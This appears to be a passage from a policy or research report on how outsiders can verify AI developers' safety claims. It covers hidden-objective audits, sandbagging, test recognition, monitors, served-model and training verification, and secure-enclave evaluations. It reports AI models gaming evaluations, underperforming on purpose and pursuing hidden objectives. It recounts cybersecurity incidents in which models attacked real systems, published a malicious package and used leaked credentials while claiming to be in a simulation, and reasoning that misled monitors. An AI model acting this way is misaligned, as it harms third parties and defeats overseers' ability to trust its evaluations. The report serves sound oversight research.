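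Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried this the following year, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automatic scoring systems used in AI training would reward, even when those systems were mistaken. For example, the model had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then looked for problems with the model without knowing about this objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not discover it.

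With only four teams, this evidence is only suggestive. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which mattered more. The difference matters to a developer because a searchable set of training records is less dangerous to share than a working copy of the model. The researchers had also planted the objective using documents that remained in the training data. A harmful tendency that arose by accident might leave no such evidence in the data.

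### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would for a customer. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured whether models can tell in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by asking them to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. If shown one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. But a model that can recognise a test when asked might not think about it otherwise, or might not change its behaviour.

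There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that tracked whether a situation seemed artificial. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The experiment required white-box access to the model, which outsiders using the ordinary interface don't have.

The problem has grown since. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR disagreed with the company mainly because it thought test recognition might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for harmful tendencies in a model. Anthropic's *Risk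 Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the tester sees violations at a rate of

2% × (1 − r).

If the model never recognises that it is being tested, 1,000 test runs would almost certainly include a violation. If it recognises 90% of tests, the rate of violations seen in testing falls from 2% to 0.2%, and there is a 14% chance that all 1,000 runs show none. At 99% recognition, that chance rises to 82%. Running ten times as many tests would bring the chance back down to 14%, but if the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal a violation.

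The tester could discard runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but this would miss some runs, because models do not always write down that they suspect a test.

More realistic tests are a better remedy, but they can be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents real internet access during a test of their hacking ability, so that they had the same tools as a human attacker. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people, which went beyond their assigned task. The model was Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened its controls on internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how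 it designs tests. By October it could resume most of its work. The new controls seem sensible, but a restricted connection also gives a model another clue that its surroundings are artificial.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Some safety rules depend on whether a model scores below a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. A model could pass such a test while still having those abilities if it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train a model to do this, or the model might do it without the developer intending it.

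*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another tried to tell them apart from normal models. Black-box methods failed because the underperforming models imitated weaker models convincingly. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising, but the auditors still could not reliably separate the two groups.

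Training worked better than detection. After further training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the underperforming models consistently performed at their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a higher score afterwards was not proof that a model had been holding back. A verifier who only wants to know what a model can do may not care why its score rose. But the training requires grey-box access, since the verifier must train the model or have the developer do it. The study used models that people had trained to underperform, so it does not estimate how often models would do so on their own.

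### Training that improves the test score

A model can also do well on a test because its developer trained it on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), Anthropic researchers trained an older Claude model on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. The model's score on that test improved, but it did no better on separate audits.

Less direct training carried over to a wider range of situations. After the researchers taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Models also improved when trained on stories about AI systems behaving well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why.

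An outside tester who sees only the score cannot tell what kind of training produced it. Keeping the questions secret only partly solves this, because a developer can train on similar cases without seeing the questions. To interpret a good score, the tester needs to know what the developer trained the model on, or to run a second test that differs substantially from anything in the training.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives reasons for caution about audits in general. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught their models to game those tests. Cotra sees a valuable role for outside groups, but says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If so, even an auditor with complete access would have no accepted procedure to follow. This objection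 applies less to narrower claims, such as the claim that a filter blocks requests for help with a nerve agent.

### Real systems that models called simulations

Four incidents at Anthropic show that a test and the real world can be confused. In each, Claude was doing a cybersecurity exercise that involved finding a secret piece of information on a fictional target machine. Claude was told in the prompts that there was no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had misconfigured them, and the models reached real systems.

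Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the three incidents known at the time. The company considered them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

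Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that its environment was a simulation.

Anthropic's researchers tested how much this stated belief mattered by restarting the model from points partway through the incident and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the exercise. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

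The models in two of the other incidents behaved differently. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided it was on a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the exercise allowed the attack because the company shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not yet studied it in the same depth.

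In these cases, the models attacked real systems while saying they were in a test, or while assuming that the exercise permitted the attacks. The more usual worry is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. A verifier therefore has to consider both how often a model judges its situation correctly and what it does when it is wrong.

Anthropic had not found signs of misconduct this serious in its audits before release. None of those audits had used a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The company has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, both always stated that the environment was simulated. This time they were correct, so Anthropic is cautious about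 using their results to predict how they would behave on real systems.

The investigation also suggests which kinds of access are most useful. Its strongest findings came from complete transcripts and from rerunning the model with altered evidence. Analysis of the model's internals only weakly suggested that its statements might differ from its internal state. An outsider with transcripts and permission to rerun the model could therefore have learned a good deal without seeing its weights. Someone with only the public interface could not have learned that the incidents had happened.

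Asking the model would not have been a reliable substitute. Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions inconsistently, and it more readily acknowledged possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply. An outside auditor would presumably have received more guarded answers.

The model's reasoning could also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

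All of this information comes from the company that made the models. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review shows what an outsider can gain from reading a company's private argument. METR examined the section of Anthropic's August risk report on whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model is one whose aims or tendencies conflict with its developer's intentions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of such harm from "very low" to "low".

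Anthropic based the section on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

The "very unlikely" claim relies on four supporting claims, none stated more strongly than "unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not share a flaw. One of the four claims is based on experience with earlier models and another on the alignment assessment of current ones. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, both could be too optimistic.

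Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote METR's review, worked only from the internal version of the report. They began before Anthropic announced deeper access for outside evaluators, so they did not have that access. Anthropic did not redact any of the review. METR changed some details after hearing from the company but did not change its conclusions.

The public version of the report left out some examples that METR could read. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders with only the public report would have overestimated one of the company's main safeguards. They still cannot judge the examples themselves, but they know that an outside reader found them troubling.

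METR nevertheless agreed, as its best guess, that the risk in July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is consistent with its verdict that the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, since a model with undiscovered dangerous tendencies could still pose little risk if it lacked the skill to act on them. METR also was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

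A judgement based on a model's limited ability becomes less reliable as models improve, and it depends on tests hard enough to show what models cannot do. By June, METR's hardest software tasks were already too easy to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models could automate AI research had also become too easy to separate strong models from one another. If models can also hide abilities, the evidence for METR's main reason is weaker still.

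METR could not check whether the internal report was complete. Anthropic chose what went into it, and METR did not collect its own evidence. The company may also have missed things. Its public report disclosed that a gap in a filter meant to stop misuse for chemical or biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months, as ai.rud.is points out. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses other admissions, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for these disclosures, but readers still have to assume that it did not leave out something worse.

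According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team from October, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. The access lets evaluators look for evidence that the company did not think to include.

Access to private data may still leave the main questions open. METR had extensive private data for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

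Addressing METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk requires a different kind of check. Someone could plant a known fault in some models, mix them with ordinary ones and count how often the company's methods identify the faulty ones, much as Taylor and colleagues did with models trained to underperform. Repeating this with several kinds of fault would give an estimate of what the methods miss, at least for faults that people know how to plant.

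## Is the model that was tested the model in use?

Customers cannot rely on even a careful safety test if their questions go to a different model. The company running the service may send some questions to a cheaper model, compress the tested model to save memory, or change the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. It may also change the model's behaviour by accident. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had stopped its service from choosing the most likely next words, so some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bug went undetected for weeks.

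To find such changes, a verifier can compare answers, compare model files, check traces of the model's internal activity, or rerun some of the work. Each method needs more access than the one before it.

### Comparing answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a service's answers with those of a copy of the model that the verifier trusts. They put 25 prompts to both and collected about ten answers to each. They then counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same token in the same position. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models write.) Their test statistic is

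(agreement within the trusted sample) + (agreement within the service's sample) − 2 × (agreement between the two samples),

where each agreement is an average over pairs of answers. If the same model wrote both samples, the result should be close to zero. To set the limit, the verifier repeats the calculation 1,000 times with both samples drawn from the trusted copy, and flags the service if its result is higher than 95% of these. An honest service therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

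The test's median detection rate was 77% across several kinds of alteration, such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between close relatives, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. They flagged 11, of which chance alone would account for one or two.

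Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to companies that resell access to commercial models, with the official service as the reference. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's. But according to the paper, a pass does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the case where a dishonest company uses a substitute model for only some answers, such as one in ten. Differences in settings between honest companies tend to shift all of a company's answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The verifier measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for the batch-wide shift, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations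 above the value expected under that model. It flags the service if the count exceeds the highest limit found for any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

With 200 requests, this method had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected the substitution in the settings where they were compared. An audit took two to eight minutes on one AI chip and cost less than $0.16 in fees. The false-alarm figure leaves out ten services with unusual settings, such as heavily compressed models. The method also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

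That failure matters for safety because a company that removed some of a model's safety training would also be serving a model closely related to the tested one. Gao and colleagues did detect more than half of the cases in which they had retrained a model once on 1,000 examples, but in those tests the altered model produced every answer.

A company might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the model it claims to use. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to allow for this by testing each question separately and combining the results so that the substitution can still be detected when only a few questions reveal it. If the company recognises every question, the method cannot detect the substitution.

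Comparing answers poses little risk to privacy, since the verifier writes the prompts, but it requires a trusted reference. *API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, which the leading companies do not publish. The test by Gao and colleagues requires only sample answers, so an auditor could save some during a safety test and compare them with the public service's answers later. A harmless change of settings could still cause a false alarm.

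### Matching the file

If the developer cooperates, the verifier can use a cryptographic commitment, as in the nerve-agent audit, to check that the file on the developer's servers is the one that was safety tested. An unchanged file always passes, and a file that differs by even one digit will almost certainly fail. The check only requires reading the file, and the verifier never sees the weights. Harmless changes also cause a failure, so a developer that compresses its model before release should have the compressed version tested.

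A match still does not show which file produced the customer's answer. Chips can sign statements about what they are running, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic do not document such a feature for their models, and that Google and Amazon do not offer it through their model services. A mathematical proof could also link an answer to a model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends such proofs to models with 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the layers, but in one comparison its simplified model's most likely next token differed from the original's about 15% of the time.

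### Why an honest rerun can differ

Other ways to link an answer to a model involve repeating the computation, but the results often differ even when everyone is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

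AI chips split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. The split depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the server is handling at once. A customer may get a different answer just because the server is busy. The numerical differences are tiny, but they can change the model's choice when two tokens have almost equal scores. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that this happened on 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens in five models, even with deliberate randomness turned off.

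One changed token can then change the rest of the answer, because the model reads what it has already written before choosing the next token. *LLM-42* (2026) finds that most of the divergence between runs arises in this way. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, Chu and colleagues measured a change on 0.48% of tokens. If each token is an independent risk, the chance that a 500-token answer comes out identical is

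0.9952^500 ≈ 9%.

A verifier who insisted on identical text would therefore accuse almost every honest company. Comparing token probabilities instead would not help, since *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) finds that they vary with the serving software even when the chosen tokens are the same. The verifier has to tolerate small differences or eliminate their causes.

### Fingerprints of internal activity

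*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact record of what happens inside a model as it writes. The final layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for each token. Once every 32 tokens, the company running the model records the 128 largest numbers and their positions, because rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones. Each record takes up 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full lists.

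To check the record, the verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The verifier compares the rough size and finer digits of each number with those in the record. It rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in rough size, or if the finer digits of the remaining numbers differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

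Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches in rough size. Adding a hidden instruction, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method raised no false alarms and caught every change in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after studying the same measurements, so the result needs to be confirmed on new data. Making the record added about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

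The method has trouble with subtler changes, such as slight retraining, small edits to the prompt, or a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. A more basic gap is that a company could have a cheap model write the answer, then run the finished text through the claimed model to produce a valid record. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the record shows only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it wrote it. Having to run the claimed model on everything would reduce the company's savings, but the customer would still be reading the output of an untested model, which is a safety problem.

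Developers have used TOPLOC in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model partly on answers generated by computers that the project did not control. The project used TOPLOC to check a random sample of these answers, rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work. Contributors did not know which answers would be checked, so they had a reason to generate all of them honestly.

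The records are small, but checking them requires the original prompts, the answers and the model's weights. For a customer of a closed model, this exposes much more than comparing answers does.

### Rerunning with a tolerance

DiFR, the method proposed by Karvonen and colleagues, checks how the company chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score. Many systems then add a random number to each score and choose the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. In honest runs, the verifier and the company choose the same token more than 98% of the time.

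For each token, the verifier calculates

gap = (highest total in the verifier's run) − (the verifier's total for the company's token).

The gap is zero if both chose the same token. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over a batch, and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues based the threshold on honest runs with different chips and software, and focused on false-alarm rates of 1% or less.

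Their measurements for Llama 3.1 8B show why the verifier needs many tokens. For an honest copy on a different type of chip, the average gap rounded to 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4 raised the average to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.21. The spread hides the difference for a single token, but averaging over 1,000 independent tokens divides the spread by √1,000, or about 32:

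- honest copy: 0.00 ± 0.001
- compressed copy: 0.04 ± 0.007

A threshold of 0.015 would be more than three standard deviations from both averages. The compressed copy also produced about nine tokens per 1,000 that the verifier's settings would have excluded, compared with less than one per 1,000 for the honest copy.

Detection was harder for a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, because honest runs on different chips varied more. The table shows the probability that a batch from an altered system scores higher than an honest batch, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

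| Alteration | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The verifier could reliably detect even the last of these within a few thousand tokens when it used the same type of chip and software as the company.

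The company does no extra computing, and the verifier makes one pass over the sampled text. But the company must share its seeds and explain how its software chooses tokens. Some companies speed up their service by using a small model to generate draft text, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Karvonen and colleagues propose a way to verify text produced this way but have not tested it.

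The verifier needs no seed when randomness is turned off. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in this way. Two were consistent with what they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two used an older conversation format, which probably explained much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that something differs, but not that the service is worse. This version of the test works best against honest mistakes, because a dishonest company could run the right model only when a customer turns randomness off.

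### Rerunning exactly

If a check tolerates small numerical differences, an operator could smuggle out information through its choice between almost equally likely tokens, or run unreported work and blame the differences on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tries to remove the tolerance by having the company record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the server processed together at each step.

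With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave identical results to the last digit, except with some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. *EigenAI* (2026) also reports exact matches in 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 chips, but small differences between H100s and older A100s.

Cankaya handles differences between chips with a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. The program matched every intermediate number checked in parts of a model with four billion parameters. The company would only need to save a short code computed from a number deep in the calculation, and each answer would either pass or fail the check. If a company misreported one answer in 1,000, rerunning 3,200 answers would have a 96% chance of catching it. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens to hundreds of ordinary processors,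 however large the service. So far the program covers only Nvidia chips and a type of model simpler than most leading ones.

Another option is software whose results do not depend on how busy the server is, which DeepSeek uses for its V4 models. This makes reruns easier, but the answers then carry no trace of how many requests were processed together. A verifier looking for hidden work might prefer software whose results do depend on that number.

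Even an exact match does not prove that the model tested is the model in use. Baker and colleagues describe a company whose declared code switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. A rerun would reproduce the switch and pass, so someone also has to inspect the code. Rerunning only the model would also not reveal whether a separate filter had screened the answer. To check that, the company would have to log the filter's decisions, and the verifier would have to rerun the filter too.

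The company might also submit records of answers that no customer received. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture all traffic into and out of a group of AI machines, so the company could not choose which records to show.

### Claims about training

Checks on a running model cannot show how the developer made it, so they cannot confirm a claim that, for example, the developer left dangerous biological data out of the training set. Early proposals relied on commitments to the training records. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) would have the developer combine codes for its data and training steps into a single signed code. The verifier could later check the records against that code and repeat the training, but for a large model, repeating it would take as much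 computation as the original run.

Proof-of-learning, which researchers devised for proving ownership of a model, makes it possible to repeat only parts of the training. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer saves its training settings, the data in the order used, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) adds the internal state of the training software. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and calculates

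error = (distance between the recomputed and claimed checkpoints) ÷ (average distance the weights moved during the segment).

The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed limit. A looser limit produces fewer false alarms but makes cheating easier.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder task, called proof-of-training-data. Someone falsely claiming to own a model gains nothing if the forgery costs more than training the model would have, but a developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to pay more. The developer therefore has to fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in a way the verifier can check. Otherwise the developer could start with weights close to those of the finished model, or arrange innocent data to steer the weights towards them.

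Choi and colleagues also found a test that a verifier can apply to every segment with little computing. For a short time after training on data, a model fits that data unusually well. This effect should peak at the next checkpoint if the developer used the declared data, and the peak should be weaker if the developer skipped much of it. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for training. The researchers tested them on GPT-2 and on models with up to about a billion parameters. They offer no mathematical guarantee and expect the checks to miss changes that affect only a few data points.

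Secretly added data is harder to find than missing data, because a model can fit all the declared data and still have learned from something else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random sample of updates. The fingerprints are designed to catch cheating even if it alters only a few weights. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to two billion parameters. For a model at the top of that range, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The method assumes that the developer cannot forge the results of a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, one of the method's intended uses, but it is a weak basis for trusting a hostile state.

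None of these tests used a model close to current scale. A trillion-parameter model is 500 times as large as the largest one that Liu and Sharma tried. Models also now learn from answers they generate during training, and Baker and colleagues note that the order of such data cannot be fixed in advance. A verifier could check these answers with the same methods used to check a public service's answers, as INTELLECT-2 did, but would still have to check how the developer used them to update the weights.

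A dishonest developer could also supply "training" code that only copies finished weights hidden in the data, so repeating the segment would give a perfect match. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program and replacing some of its parts with the verifier's own.

### Where the prompts and weights would be kept

Reruns require someone to keep customers' prompts, which may include medical records or state secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic let some customers choose to have no data stored, and nobody could later rerun the conversations of customers who do. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model, so the obstacle is privacy.

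They suggest several ways to reduce the exposure. The company could delete prompts after a few days unless a check had found a problem. Large customers could keep their own records and supply them on request. Customers with little data could tell the verifier that the service was what they had paid for, though they might not notice a slightly smaller model. The company could also send the verifier a code for each conversation and keep only the conversations that the verifier picked at random. But if the company learned too soon which conversations had been picked, it might handle them differently.

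The verifier also needs the weights, which a developer is unlikely to hand over. Baker and colleagues would therefore rerun the sampled answers on a small group of computers that both sides guard, much like the data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Ordinary processors running Cankaya's program could rerun the answers without either side trusting another AI chip. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes instead that the company record codes for the model's internal activity and let the customer recompute selected parts inside a secure enclave.

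Training checks would put more at risk, because they need the data and code as well as the weights. Choi and colleagues assumed that the verifier could be trusted with all of it and left confidentiality to later work. Liu and Sharma aim to publish a proof that does not disclose the training method, but a verifier still needs access to the training data to confirm that a particular item was left out of it.

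A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up two petabytes, even without the state of the training software. The developer could keep the checkpoints on its own machines and give the verifier a commitment to each as training proceeds. For each segment the verifier chose, only two checkpoints and the data used between them would have to enter the guarded building.

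## Can a model be tested without being revealed?

When outsiders test a closed model with secret questions, they nearly always have to send the questions to the developer, because the developer keeps the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights just so that it could keep its questions secret. Evaluators instead rely on contracts and the developer's promise not to keep logs.

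Test questions can still reach the training data by accident. Xu and others (2024), cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of leaked questions in about half of the 31 models they examined.

A secure enclave could keep both the test questions and the model's weights private by running the test in a protected part of a processor that neither side can look into. A zero-knowledge proof could keep at least the weights private. The developer runs the test on its own machines and then proves that the answers came from the promised model.

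### A test in a sealed computer

An enclave's security starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so the machine's owner can copy the memory but not read it.

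A test then has five steps.

1. Both sides read and approve the program that will put the questions to the model. They can write it using mock versions of the model and the questions, so neither has to show the real ones.
2. One side starts the enclave, and the chip signs a short code for each layer of software running in it. Both sides compare these codes with the ones they expect. This is the attestation.
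3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them in.
4. The evaluator does the same with the questions.
5. The program runs and sends the agreed result to one side or both. The enclave shuts down and destroys its temporary key.

The side that starts the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other privilege.

An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the enclave accepted remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip had signed the attestation. Trask and colleagues use an operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled. They also want every layer above the chip maker's own code to be public and to produce an identical file whenever someone builds it from source. One honest person could then expose a substitution by rebuilding the software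 and finding that its identifying code differs from the attested one.

The first step is harder when the code is a trade secret, as the code for running a leading model often is. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out. The evaluator can't read the hidden code but knows that this code can't pass on the questions.

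### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tried this in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio for the institute's secret questions.

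Each organisation approved the code without seeing the other's weights or data, and the result went only to the researcher who had started the run. But that researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer normally wants to hide. Creating and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. Participants asked for something as simple as the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

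Both the model and the data were public, so the trial could not show whether a company would trust an enclave with a real secret. Google trusted one with a real secret in 2026. That August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against confidential questions. The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud.

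Brundage's organisation AVERI ran one of the tests. It used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from a reserve held for AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could not see the questions or answers.

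AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and marked them by hand, so the answers themselves left the enclave, not just a pass or fail. This did Google little harm, because it already sells access to the model and any customer can collect its answers. The enclave's benefit was that it kept Google from reading the questions.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot also fell short of the design. Google's software for running Gemini includes proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

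That last gap matters most because an enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test, and it supplied some of the evidence that the enclave was sound. People from Google, AVERI, OpenMined, MLCommons and the Singapore institute, all of which took part in the pilot, wrote the report, which gives no scores. The pilot is good evidence that a large company will put a commercial model into an enclave with someone else's secret questions, but weaker evidence that the questions would have been safe if Google had tried to get them.

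Others are adopting the same tools. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical models on patients' records without exposing the records or the models' code. The US agency NIST says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to work with OpenMined on private evaluations.

### What sealing the test costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that links a test result to the model a customer later uses. The enclave publishes a signed record linking the model, the test and the score. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which loads the weights only if they match that record. The customer gets a signed statement linking the answer to the audited model and its score. The weight check would also catch honest mistakes, such as putting the wrong version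 into service.

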